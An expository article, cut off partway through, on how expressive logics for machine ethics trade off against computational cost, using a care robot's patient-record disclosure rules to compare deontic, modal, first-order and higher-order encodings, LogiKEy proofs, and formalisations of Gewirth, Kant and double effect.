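# Expressiveness and Computational Cost in Logics for Machine Ethics

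## Norms, logics and the cost of reasoning

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose behaviour meets moral standards. One approach is to write those standards as formulas of a formal logic (a language with exact rules for what follows from what) and have a program work out which actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden. This approach is attractive because people can read and debate the rules before anything runs, and can check the derivation of each verdict.

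A logic's expressiveness is what it can state, and it can be judged by which situations its formulas can distinguish. If two situations differ morally but no formula is true in one and false in the other, the logic cannot express that difference. Reasoning in a more expressive logic usually takes more computation, and for some logics no program can answer every question correctly. Builders therefore often work in a fragment, which allows only some of a logic's formulas, though researchers dispute whether they should.

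A small norm is enough to show where the expense comes from. Suppose a care robot looks after patients and can read their health records. Its instructions about disclosure have four parts:

- (a) The robot must not disclose any patient's record to any other person.
- (b) It may do so if the patient consents.
- (c) If it discloses without consent, it must tell the patient within 24 hours.
- (d) It must not knowingly mislead the patient about this.

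Part (a) is about every patient and every other person, including people who have not arrived yet, so it needs quantifiers ("for every", "there is"). Part (b) is an explicit permission that makes an exception to (a). Part (c) applies only after the robot has broken (a), and it has a deadline. Part (d) depends on what the robot knows.

### Four families of logic

Propositional logic has the smallest vocabulary. Its atoms are whole statements, and it joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→). Let d stand for "the robot discloses Ana's record to Ben", c for "Ana consents" and v for "a violation has occurred". Parts (a) and (b) together then become

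(d ∧ ¬c) → v

This covers Ana and Ben and nobody else. A ward with fifty patients needs one such formula for each combination of patient and visitor.

First-order logic opens up the atoms. It has variables for individuals, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Now one formula does for everybody, with x for the patient, y for the record and z for the recipient:

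∀x ∀y ∀z ((Patient(x) ∧ RecordOf(y, x) ∧ Person(z) ∧ z ≠ x ∧ Discloses(y, z) ∧ ¬Consents(x, y, z)) → Violation(y, z))

Modal logic instead adds operators for describing what holds in other possible situations, which logicians call worlds. The formula □p is true at a world when p is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇p is true when p is true at one or more of them. What "accessible" means depends on the application. If the accessible worlds are the ones compatible with everything the robot knows, then □ means "the robot knows that" and is usually written K. Two situations can agree on every fact about records and visitors but differ in whether the robot knows those facts. Part (d) treats these situations differently, and a formula containing K can distinguish them.

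Higher-order logic lets variables range over properties and relations as well as individuals. For example, "No rule the hospital adopts may allow disclosure without consent" quantifies over rules, which are naturally understood as properties of acts. The disclosure norm itself doesn't quantify over properties or relations, but people in machine ethics use higher-order logic anyway, largely because they can define other logics inside it.

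### Standard deontic logic

None of the formulas so far contains the word "must". Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, supplies it. The benchmark is standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes as the most cited and studied system in the field. It adds to propositional logic an operator O, where Op reads "it is obligatory that p". Permission and prohibition come by definition: p is permissible (Pp) when ¬p is not obligatory, and impermissible when ¬p is obligatory. Besides the tautologies of propositional logic and the rule of modus ponens (from p and p → q, infer q), the system has two axioms and a rule:

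- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op.

The system is also called KD, after its axioms. Necessitation makes logical truths obligatory, which sounds odd, but most deontic logicians accept it for convenience. Since p → (p ∨ q) is a tautology, necessitation gives O(p → (p ∨ q)), and by K, Op then implies O(p ∨ q). Under this logic, a robot that must tell Ana about a leak is also obliged to either tell Ana or wipe its log.

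In the possible-worlds reading, a world's ideal (or acceptable) worlds are those in which everything obligatory at that world is true. Op is true at a world when p is true in all of its ideal worlds, and Pp is true when p is true in at least one. The only condition is seriality, which requires every world to have at least one ideal world. Axiom D follows because p and ¬p cannot both be true in that ideal world, and so cannot both be obligatory. The logic deliberately omits the principle Op → p. The actual world need not be one of its own ideal worlds, so the logic can represent a robot that breaks its rules.

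Parts (a) and (b) already conflict once Ana consents. If (a) is written as O¬d and (b) as c → Pd, her consent implies Pd, which is defined as ¬O¬d and so contradicts (a). Whoever writes the rules can add "unless the patient consents" to (a), but must then revise (a) again for court orders, emergencies and any later exceptions. Classical logics, including standard deontic logic, allow no other solution, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The conclusion of a defeasible rule normally follows, but an exception or a stronger rule can withdraw it.

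Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, distinguish two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm explicitly grants it. Their traffic example shows why strong permission needs separate treatment in the logic. One rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights, and a sign says "U-turn permitted". Suppose the sign enters the logic as a rule that obliges drivers to turn. If that rule is the stronger one, every driver at the lights must make a U-turn, although the sign was only meant to allow one. If neither rule is stronger, the logic draws no conclusion either way and the U-turn is only weakly permitted. One of their remedies is a defeater, a rule that can block the prohibition but can't establish any conclusion itself. If the hospital later banned sending records by email,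 the ban would end the robot's weak permission to email Ana's record to her sister, but a strong permission based on Ana's consent could still stand as an exception.

Standard deontic logic cannot distinguish between what a rulebook permits and what it doesn't address. One of its theorems is that everything is either obligatory, optional or impermissible, so anything the rulebook doesn't address counts as permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website that stored people's search data before any law addressed the practice. The legal system had neither forbidden nor allowed it, but the logic cannot express this without an extra operator for "according to this normative system".

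Part (c) is a contrary-to-duty obligation, an obligation that applies because another one has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists everyday examples, such as fines for overdue library books and apologies for broken promises, and notes that much of moral and legal life involves making the best of a bad situation. The ideal-worlds picture handles such obligations poorly because the robot keeps the record to itself in every ideal world, so those worlds don't show what it owes Ana after a leak. If t stands for "the robot tells Ana", O¬d entails both O(d → t) and O(d → ¬t). Writing the rule as d → Ot instead leads to Chisholm's paradox, in which four plainly consistent sentences yield a contradiction.

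Governatori and colleagues' logic has a connective, ⊗, for chains of obligations in which each takes effect if the one before it fails, so (a) and (c) could become "¬Disclose ⊗ TellWithin24Hours". In their invoice example, a customer misses the seven-day deadline, fails to pay the 5% interest that follows, and finally pays with 10%. If the obligations are three separate rules, she has violated two of them, but if they form a single chain, she has complied with the contract, though not in the best way. However, the 24 hours are only part of a proposition's name, so the formula doesn't distinguish hour 23 from hour 25, and another program has to track the time. To reason about the 24-hour deadline itself, a logic needs operators for time.

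Part (d) can fairly be rendered as "it is obligatory that the robot not both know that p is false and bring it about that Ana believes p". This takes four operators, O for obligation and one each for the robot's knowledge, Ana's belief, and bringing something about.

### Three questions about a formula

How much computation reasoning takes depends on the problem being solved. Halpern and Rêgo (2018) give the standard definitions in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*. A model for a modal formula, or Kripke structure, consists of a set of states (worlds), a specification of which atoms are true at each state, and an accessibility relation between states. A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some state of some model, and valid if it is true at every state of every model. Model checking determines whether a formula holds in a given model.

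Deciding whether anyone could obey all the hospital's rules at once is a satisfiability problem. Deciding whether the rules oblige the robot to tell Ana is a validity problem for the formula "if these rules and these facts, then Ot". Checking last night's log for a breach is model checking. The first two amount to one problem, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

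Model checking takes far less computation than testing satisfiability. To check a modal formula, a program works through the subformulas from smallest to largest, using earlier results to mark the states where each one is true. With 20 subformulas, 1,000 states and 10,000 accessibility links, this takes roughly 220,000 steps. A satisfiability test starts without a model, so the program has to search for one. Even in propositional logic, 50 atoms allow 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, about 10¹⁵.

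But someone has to supply the model, with every relevant fact settled, including whether Ana consented, who was in the corridor and what the robot knew. Models also grow fast. If the situation involves 30 independent yes-or-no facts, a model with one state for each combination has over a billion states, so a running time polynomial in the size of the model can still be impractically long.

### Complexity classes and the ladder

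Complexity theory measures an algorithm by how its running time or memory grows with the length of the input, in the worst case. Five classes are enough here:

- P holds the problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a polynomial in the input length n, such as n or n². These are the tractable problems.
- NP holds the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard.
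- co-NP is the mirror image: every "no" has such a proof.
- PSPACE holds the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME allows time exponential in a polynomial of n.

P lies inside both NP and co-NP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, and they believe, without proof, that P, NP and PSPACE differ too. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in it can be translated efficiently into that problem, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. For an input of length 100, an n² algorithm takes 10,000 steps, while a 2ⁿ algorithm running at a billion steps a second takes about 40 trillion years.

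The general picture for the logics above looks like this:

| Logic | Satisfiability | Validity | Checking one finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional Horn clauses | linear time | polynomial time | linear time |
| Propositional logic | NP-complete | co-NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Knowledge of one agent (S5) | NP-complete | co-NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Modal logics K and KD; S5 with two or more agents | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
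| S5 with two or more agents and common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial time |
| First-order logic | not even semi-decidable | semi-decidable | always halts; time grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Higher-order logic, standard semantics | not even semi-decidable | not even semi-decidable | always halts; one property variable over n individuals has 2ⁿ values |

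A Horn clause is a rule with any number of positive conditions and at most one positive conclusion, such as "if Ana consents and the doctor asks, the robot may disclose". A program can check whether a set of these rules is satisfiable without guessing. It starts from the known facts, counts the conditions still missing for each rule, and adds the rule's conclusion when the count reaches zero. If the count reaches zero for a rule with no conclusion, which bans some combination of facts, the set is unsatisfiable. The program processes each condition once, so its running time is linear, as William Dowling and Jean Gallier showed in 1984. Horn clauses cannot express a choice among conclusions, such as "the patient or her guardian has consented".

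Full propositional logic allows such choices, and they can multiply. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that its satisfiability problem is NP-complete. A satisfying combination of truth values is easy to check once found, but no known method finds one quickly for every input. This result concerns worst cases, and modern solvers regularly solve industrial formulas with millions of clauses.

The step up to PSPACE goes back to a 1977 theorem by Richard Ladner. *On the Complexity of Elementary Modal Logics* (2008) states the theorem, which covers K (the basic modal logic, with no condition on accessibility) and several stronger systems, and sketches the proof. Ladner started from statements of the form "for every value of q₁ there is a value of q₂ such that ..." and turned each into a modal formula whose models have to contain a tree of worlds. The tree splits in two at each "for every" and continues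 as a single branch at each "there is". A formula that fits on a few pages can force thirty splits, which produce more than a billion leaves. An algorithm can visit the tree one branch at a time, so it needs only modest memory, but it may take an enormous amount of time. Halpern and Rêgo's version of the theorem includes systems with the serial condition, and so covers KD, the standard deontic logic. KD is PSPACE-complete, like K, so ruling out conflicts between obligations doesn't change the complexity class.

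Stronger axioms can make reasoning easier. S5, a common logic of knowledge, is stronger than K, yet its complexity drops to NP. Halpern and Rêgo trace the drop to negative introspection, the axiom that an agent who does not know p knows that she does not know it. With that axiom, every satisfiable formula has a model with no more states than the formula has symbols, so a program can guess the model and check it. This advantage disappears with a second agent, and part (d) of the disclosure norm has two, a robot and a patient. S5 with two or more modalities is PSPACE-complete (*Generalized Modal Satisfiability*, 2008). Common knowledge (everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end) raises the complexity to EXPTIME, a result Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses published in 1992.

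Exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations, however, need not make reasoning slow. Governatori and colleagues prove that the conclusions of their defeasible logic, which includes weak and strong permission and chains of obligations, can be computed in linear time. The trade-off is a more limited syntax. An obligation can appear among a rule's conditions, but the logic does not allow one deontic operator inside another, and it has no quantifiers.

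With first-order logic, the question becomes whether the program ever stops rather than how long it takes. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. Kurt Gödel showed around 1930 that every valid first-order formula has a proof, so a program that lists all proofs will eventually confirm any valid formula. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can recognise all the invalid ones. First-order validity is therefore semi-decidable, which means that a program can confirm every valid formula but may run forever on an invalid one. If the robot asks whether its rules entail a permission to disclose, and they don't, it may wait indefinitely without knowing whether an answer will come. Its designers have to set a time limit and decide what the robot does when time runs out.

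Higher-order logic is not even semi-decidable under standard semantics, where a variable for properties ranges over all properties. A few higher-order axioms can describe the natural numbers exactly, so each truth of arithmetic corresponds to a valid formula. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, no program can list exactly the truths of arithmetic, so none can list exactly the valid formulas. Leon Henkin's alternative semantics restores semi-decidability by letting property variables range over a restricted collection of properties.

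### Grounding

If there are finitely many individuals and all have names, a program can replace a rule that contains variables with one copy for each combination of individuals. This common technique, called grounding, turns first-order reasoning that might never stop into a propositional problem that a solver can finish, at least in principle.

The drawback is the number of copies, which is nᵏ for a rule with k variables over n individuals. The first-order version of the disclosure rule has three variables, for patient, record and recipient, so with 1,000 individuals it has a billion copies. At 100 bytes each, they take up 100 gigabytes. Even a linear-time algorithm helps little, because its running time is proportional to the number of copies.

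The program can greatly reduce the number of copies by skipping every combination in which the "patient" is a visitor or the record belongs to someone else. If the ward has 50 patients with one record each, and 200 people who might see a record, about 10,000 copies remain. The deadline in part (c) increases this to 14.4 million if the program makes a separate copy for each minute of the 24 hours.

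Grounding also narrows the rule. Part (a) protects any patient from disclosure to any other person, but the grounded version covers only the patients and people on the list. If a stranger asks for Ana's record, the grounded version has no rule about him until someone adds his name and runs the grounding again.

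## Higher-order logic in LogiKEy

Deontic logicians do not agree on which logic is best, and writing a theorem prover for even one candidate is slow, specialised work. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) therefore uses classical higher-order logic, which is highly complex, as a host and defines deontic logics inside it, so that software written for the host can reason in all of them. The framework, LogiKEy, runs mainly on Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program in which people write proofs and the computer checks each step) that can also call automatic provers.

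LogiKEy has three layers. The bottom layer holds the logics, and the middle layer holds theories written in those logics, such as a data protection law or a philosopher's account of rights. The top layer holds applications, such as a module that vets each action a robot's planner proposes before the robot carries it out. If a theory gives absurd results, its author can replace the logic and keep the same provers.

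### A shallow embedding, step by step

The truth of "the robot tells Ana" depends on the world, so the embedding treats the sentence as a function that takes a world and returns true or false. Higher-order logic can name such functions directly with the notation λw. A, which means the function that takes w and returns A. Embedding standard deontic logic then takes five steps.

1. Introduce a type for worlds. A proposition is a function from worlds to truth values.
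2. Define the connectives world by world. For example, ¬φ becomes λw. ¬(φ w), the function that is true wherever φ is false.
3. Introduce a relation R, where R w v means that v is one of w's ideal worlds, and define Oφ as λw. ∀v (R w v → φ v). "Obligatory" is now a quantifier over ideal worlds.
4. Define "φ is valid" as ∀w (φ w).
5. Add seriality as an axiom: ∀w ∃v R w v.

Suppose a user asks whether an obligation to tell Ana implies a permission to tell her, Ot → Pt. Isabelle unfolds the definitions and gets

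∀w (∀v (R w v → t v) → ∃v (R w v ∧ t v))

No deontic operator is left, so any prover for classical logic can work on the formula, and the Sledgehammer command sends it to several of them. The formula holds because seriality gives w an ideal world, and t is true there. Axiom D is therefore a theorem, and axiom K and necessitation follow even without seriality. If the user suspects that a formula is invalid, the model finder Nitpick can search small sets of worlds for a counterexample.

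The embedding is "shallow" because it translates formulas directly into their meanings. A deep embedding would store each formula as a data structure and evaluate it piece by piece, and proofs about it would typically need induction, which hinders automation. One more definition adds quantifiers by translating "for every x, Φ" as λw. ∀x (Φ x w). The variable x can range over patients or over properties of patients, so part (a) of the disclosure norm can cover every patient without being grounded over a list of names.

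If one of these definitions were wrong, the user would be proving theorems of a different logic. A faithfulness theorem rules this out by showing that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Logicians prove it by hand, matching the models of the two logics, and Benzmüller and colleagues treat it as their main test of success for the bottom layer. They point out that a proof on paper can't show that the code is free of bugs, so they also recommend testing it on benchmark problems. The theorem doesn't show whether the formulas capture what the hospital meant or how long a prover will need.

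### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published his paradox about contrary-to-duty obligations in 1963. Adding just one rule, a ban on false alarms, to the disclosure norm reproduces the paradox. Let d stand for "the robot discloses Ana's record to Ben" and t for "the robot tells Ana about a leak". Ana has not consented.

1. O¬d: the robot must not disclose the record.
2. O(¬d → ¬t): it ought to be that, if the robot doesn't disclose, it doesn't tell Ana about a leak.
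3. d → Ot: if the robot discloses, it must tell her.
4. d: the robot discloses.

Sentences 3 and 4 give Ot by modus ponens. By axiom K, sentence 2 implies O¬d → O¬t, which together with sentence 1 gives O¬t. So the robot must tell Ana and must not tell her, which contradicts axiom D.

Rewriting one of the conditionals removes the contradiction but makes that conditional redundant. If sentence 3 becomes O(d → t), it follows from sentence 1. If sentence 2 becomes ¬d → O¬t, it follows from sentence 4, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. In ordinary English the four sentences are consistent and none follows from the others, but no version in standard deontic logic has both properties.

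Classical logic lets anything follow from a contradiction, including conclusions that have nothing to do with Ana. Benzmüller and colleagues show this with a case based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies must process personal data lawfully and must erase data they have processed unlawfully, while a separate agreement obliges them to keep data they process lawfully. In the case, a company has unlawfully processed data about a European called Peter. Using standard deontic logic, Isabelle derived a contradiction from these statements within milliseconds. It also proved that the company must erase the data, that it must keep the data, and that somebody called Mary must be killed.

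### Obligatory, given that

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O with a two-place operator, where O(p/q) means "p is obligatory, given q". In Lennart Åqvist's system E, a model has a betterness relation between worlds instead of a division into ideal and non-ideal worlds. O(p/q) is true when p holds in all the best worlds among those where q holds. Chisholm's sentences become O(¬d/⊤), O(¬t/¬d), O(t/d) and d, where ⊤ is any tautology and so imposes no condition.

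A ranking of four worlds satisfies them all. In the best world, the robot neither discloses nor raises an alarm. In the second-best, it discloses and tells Ana. In the third, it raises a false alarm, and in the worst, it discloses and keeps quiet. The two obligations no longer conflict because the obligation not to disclose concerns all four worlds, while the obligation to tell Ana concerns only the two where the robot discloses.

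The embedding of E takes about 30 lines of Isabelle code. When Benzmüller and colleagues ran the GDPR case in it, Nitpick found a model of the rules and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary. The provers used to look for a contradiction timed out.

In exchange, E connects rules to facts more loosely, since O(t/d) and d do not together yield an unconditional Ot. Unconditional obligations still describe the best worlds, so in the GDPR case E entails that the company ought to keep Peter's data, even though it has already processed them unlawfully. A program that uses E therefore has to query what is obligatory given the violation. José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed another dyadic logic, also available in LogiKEy, with separate operators for what ideally ought to be the case and what actually ought to be the case once a violation has occurred.

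Case(x, y, z) abbreviates "x is a patient, y is x's record, and z is a person other than x". Without the deadline, parts (a) and (c) of the disclosure norm look like this in E:

(a) ∀x ∀y ∀z O(¬Discloses(y, z) / Case(x, y, z))

(c) ∀x ∀y ∀z O(Tells(x, y, z) / Case(x, y, z) ∧ Discloses(y, z) ∧ ¬Consents(x, y, z))

For Ana and Ben, let φ be the whole condition in (c) and ψ the telling. Isabelle unfolds the rule into

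∀w ((φ w ∧ ∀v (φ v → R w v)) → ψ w)

where R w v now means that w is at least as good as v. In words: take the worlds where the robot has leaked Ana's record to Ben without her consent, pick the best of them, and the robot tells her in each one. Part (b) also fits. O(¬d/⊤) doesn't imply O(¬d/c), where c is Ana's consent, so a permission to disclose given consent no longer contradicts the general ban.

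Xavier Parent has proved that propositional E is decidable. One explanation is that its translations need only two variables, reused throughout, and Michael Mortimer proved in 1975 that first-order logic with two variables is decidable. Carmo and Jones published decidability results for their own logic in 2013. But quantifiers over patients and records bring in all of first-order logic, so no algorithm can answer every question about rules like (a) and (c). This problem didn't arise in the GDPR test because there were only two data items and two people, so each "for every" amounted to a short list.

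### Gewirth's principle

So far first-order quantifiers have been enough, but an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth needs higher-order ones. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose is rationally committed to the Principle of Generic Consistency, the principle that every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being. He argues in the first person. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods and must therefore claim a right to them. The argument doesn't depend on which agent I am, so every agent has the same right.

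In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) turned the argument into an Isabelle proof. To do this, they extended Carmo and Jones's logic in several ways.

The word "I" is an indexical, meaning its reference depends on who is speaking. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller borrowed the philosopher David Kaplan's treatment, in which a sentence's meaning is a function from contexts to propositions. Their contexts consist of an agent and a world. A sentence is indexically valid if it is true in every context at that context's world. The standard example is "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been elsewhere.

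The premise about "any purpose whatever" needs higher-order quantification. A purpose is a state of affairs the agent wants to bring about, so the formalisation gives purposes the same type as sentence meanings, which are functions, and the quantifier ranges over these functions. The argument also mixes two kinds of modality, since freedom and well-being have to be possible but not guaranteed, and other people have to be obliged to respect them.

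The two people did much of the work. They wrote nine axioms linking agency, goodness, need, interference and obligation, and they defined a right to something as an obligation on everyone not to interfere with the holder's having it. Gewirth had not stated some of these axioms in his argument. One replaces "ought implies can" with "ought implies ought to can", which means that if something is obligatory, it ought to be possible. Another says that if an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, it ought to come about.

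Nitpick found a model of the axioms with one context, one individual and two worlds, which shows that they are consistent. Automatic provers proved all the sub-arguments, and Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop.

This establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms should be accepted. On that question, the formal version helps Gewirth's critics as much as his supporters. He claimed to start from purely logical, non-moral considerations, but many philosophers doubt that needing something can give anyone a right to it. In the Isabelle proof, "ought" enters through the axiom about necessary goods, so critics can identify the exact step they reject. The axiom about interference is also stronger than it looks. Because it is an equivalence, it implies that whenever something is impossible, somebody is interfering with it, even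 if the real cause is an illness. Finally, a model with one individual is a weak test of a theory about rights that agents hold against each other.

### Kant's universal law

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, used the same Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's logic for a different theory, Immanuel Kant's. Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on maxims that they can will as universal laws. Singh represents a maxim as a triple of circumstances, act and goal, for example "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". Her version of the formula, which follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, prohibits a maxim if it would stop achieving its goal once everyone acted on it. It prohibits the false promise because nobody would lend if everyone made such promises.

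The formula quantifies over maxims, which contain propositions and acts, so the axiom is higher-order. The whole formalisation adds about 100 lines to the base logic. While writing it, Singh discovered that the axiom is inconsistent unless it excludes badly formed maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Nitpick then found a model of the corrected version.

With this axiom, Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. Both proofs assume that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it, which defeats the purpose of a lie but not of a joke. Isabelle also proves that you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, a case that has troubled Kantians for two centuries. This last result is weaker than it sounds. As Singh notes beside the proof, it doesn't use the common-sense assumptions she took from Korsgaard's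 discussion, which were too weak to produce a prohibition.

Singh also wrote eight tests of fidelity to Kant. For example, obligations must never contradict each other, and the system must be able to prohibit natural acts like killing as well as conventional ones like promising. Her formalisation passes all eight, the philosopher Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passes two, and the base logic alone passes none. She checked her formalisation against these tests as she developed it, so its perfect score is unsurprising.

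A person still has to supply the maxim and the background facts, and the choice of maxim can decide the verdict. For instance, a man called John Doe could adopt a maxim of lying for money that applies only to people with his name. That maxim passes the formula because hardly anyone else is called John Doe. Singh counts this as an open limitation. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, avoids it by leaving circumstances out of maxims. His system is a quantified modal logic with operators for willing, causing, and acting for a purpose, and it universalises a maxim mechanically by replacing names with variables. "The robot discloses Ana's record to Ben to calm Ben" becomes "every agent who wills that someone be calm discloses some record to that person". Unless somebody includes Ana's consent in the description of the act, disclosing with consent and disclosing without it have the same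 maxim.

### What undecidability costs

LogiKEy uses Henkin's semantics for higher-order logic, so validity is semi-decidable and a search for a proof may never end. In practice the user sets a time limit, which was 20 seconds in the GDPR case. If the prover reaches the limit, the result is inconclusive, because the formula may be invalid or its proof may take longer to find.

Nitpick closes part of this gap by finding counterexamples, which show that a formula is invalid. But it searches only finite models, and some logics need infinite ones. In his master's thesis, Paul Meder embedded a temporal version of STIT, a family of logics about what agents bring about. The axioms of that version force its models to be infinite, and the model finders gave no response. When every counterexample to an invalid formula is infinite, the user gets neither a proof nor a refutation.

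LogiKEy also requires expert labour. Whoever embeds a new logic has to know higher-order logic and the embedding technique, and then prove by hand that the embedding is faithful. Benzmüller and colleagues call representing deontic logics in this way "an art". They recommend a team of logicians, lawyers, ethicists and practitioners for the middle layer. Using an existing embedding is much easier, and they report successful student projects from bachelor's level upwards.

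LogiKEy's developers give two replies to the objection that higher-order logic is undecidable. First, LogiKEy is meant for experimenting with logics and rulebooks before deployment, and undecidability often wasn't an obstacle in their case studies. When a proof search fails, the user can rerun it, add a lemma or switch to another logic. Second, they argue that the undecidability of higher-order logic doesn't carry over to the logics embedded in it. A decidable problem in modal logic becomes a decidable problem in a fragment of higher-order logic, and Isabelle passes such problems to solvers specialised for those fragments.

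This is a good defence of LogiKEy as a design tool. Benzmüller and colleagues go further and say that the GDPR case demonstrates reasoning about violations at run time. The evidence for that is slight, because the example has only two people and two data items. A care robot can't add a lemma while a visitor waits at the desk, and the argument from decidable fragments may not apply to rules that quantify over an open-ended population.

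### Changing the logic under a language model

A language model could do some of the experts' work by translating ordinary sentences into formulas. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) used LogiKEy to test whether the choice of target logic matters for this translation. They wrote or adapted 103 short cases, each with a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation meant to connect them. Of these, 47 are about bioethics, and the rest cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and the relations between notions such as "obligatory" and "permitted".

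A language model translates each case into the chosen logic and sketches a proof, and Isabelle tries to complete it. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. Farjami and colleagues ran this with two older language models, DeepSeek-V1 and GPT-4o, and four logics: first-order logic, standard deontic logic (KD), system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. Each cell below gives the DeepSeek figure first, then the GPT-4o figure.

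| Logic | All cases verified | Bioethics verified | Common sense verified | Mean time when successful | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 43%, 40% | 15%, 13% | 90%, 80% | 109 s, 104 s | 3.9%, 2.9% |
| KD | 77%, 78% | 68%, 77% | 70%, 50% | 65 s, 59 s | 7.8%, 1.9% |
| System E | 60%, 51% | 53%, 38% | 70%, 60% | 69 s, 65 s | 16.5%, 12.6% |
| Carmo and Jones | 61%, 75% | 66%, 83% | 40%, 50% | 60 s, 50 s | 19.4%, 5.8% |

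All three deontic logics beat first-order logic by a wide margin on bioethics, but first-order logic did best on common sense. KD needed the fewest revisions, averaging 0.4 to 0.6 per success, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for first-order logic. Farjami and colleagues credit the deontic logics' built-in principles. KD's axiom D lets a proof go directly from "obligatory" to "permitted", while first-order logic needs that step added as a premise.

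In one of their cases, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the hypothesis is that you ought to treat him. With KD, GPT-4o represented "this fact is a reason for that act" as a single propositional constant, which lost the link between the reason and the obligation it was supposed to support. With the richer operators of Carmo and Jones's logic, it wrote both competing reasons as conditional obligations, then added that the reason to treat takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. Of the four logics, only this one yielded a verified explanation.

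KD's overall lead should still be interpreted with caution. The first-order translations use quantified variables for events and their participants, while the KD prompt specifies one propositional constant per action. KD may have done better partly because its formulas were coarser, which made proofs easier. None of the dataset's categories is devoted to contrary-to-duty obligations, where KD breaks down. With GPT-4o, its overall lead over Carmo and Jones's logic is three cases out of 103.

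Isabelle verifies only that the hypothesis follows from the formulas, which the language model wrote and could supplement with new premises until the proof succeeded. In the fever case, its first revision under KD added a rule that one ought to treat when the reason against treatment is undercut and the benefit is the primary consideration. That rule is close to assuming the answer, and it could be added in a logic of any expressiveness.

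## The doctrine of double effect in a first-order calculus and in propositional planning

Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes do something harmful, as long as the harm is a side effect of a good act and not its purpose or means. Philosophers usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine is a demanding test for a logic because whether an act is permissible depends on intentions and causes as well as outcomes. Researchers have encoded it in a first-order modal logic, where a search for a proof may never end, and in a propositional planning language, where every check terminates. Because both encodings formalize the same doctrine, they can be compared clause by clause.

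Suppose Ana collapses while Ben is visiting the next bed. The robot could call the emergency team over the loudspeaker and name her condition, which Ben would overhear. Or it could tell Ben her condition so that he runs for a doctor. Either way, Ana gets help and Ben learns something private. In the first case, help would come even if Ben heard nothing, so the disclosure to Ben is a side effect. In the second, help comes because he knows, so the disclosure is a means and the doctrine rules it out.

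Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, divide the doctrine into five clauses:

- The status clause: the action is not forbidden in itself.
- The balance clause: its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than some fixed amount.
- The intention clause: the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The means clause: the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
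- The regret clause: if there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act.

They illustrate why intention matters with two self-driving cars, each of which has to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The options, utilities and outcomes are the same for both cars, yet only the car without this intention complies with the doctrine. A program that checks compliance therefore needs access to the agent's intentions. It can't always infer them from utilities, because an agent may value something highly without intending it. Most people would love to win a million dollars but don't intend to, since they know it is out of reach.

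### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deontic cognitive event calculus builds on the event calculus, a set of first-order axioms about how events change the world. A fluent is a state of affairs that can start or stop holding, such as dead(P). The formula holds(f, t) means that fluent f holds at time t, and happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at t.

The calculus adds modal operators that take an agent, a time and a formula. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t, and B, D and I do the same for belief, desire and intention. Further operators cover perception, communication and common knowledge. Since φ can contain operators of its own, part (d) of the disclosure norm poses no difficulty. The situation it forbids includes

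K(robot, t, ¬p ∧ B(ana, t, p))

which means that the robot knows p is false and that Ana believes it. Obligations are conditional, as in system E. O(a, t, σ, χ) means that at time t, in situation σ, agent a ought to make χ true.

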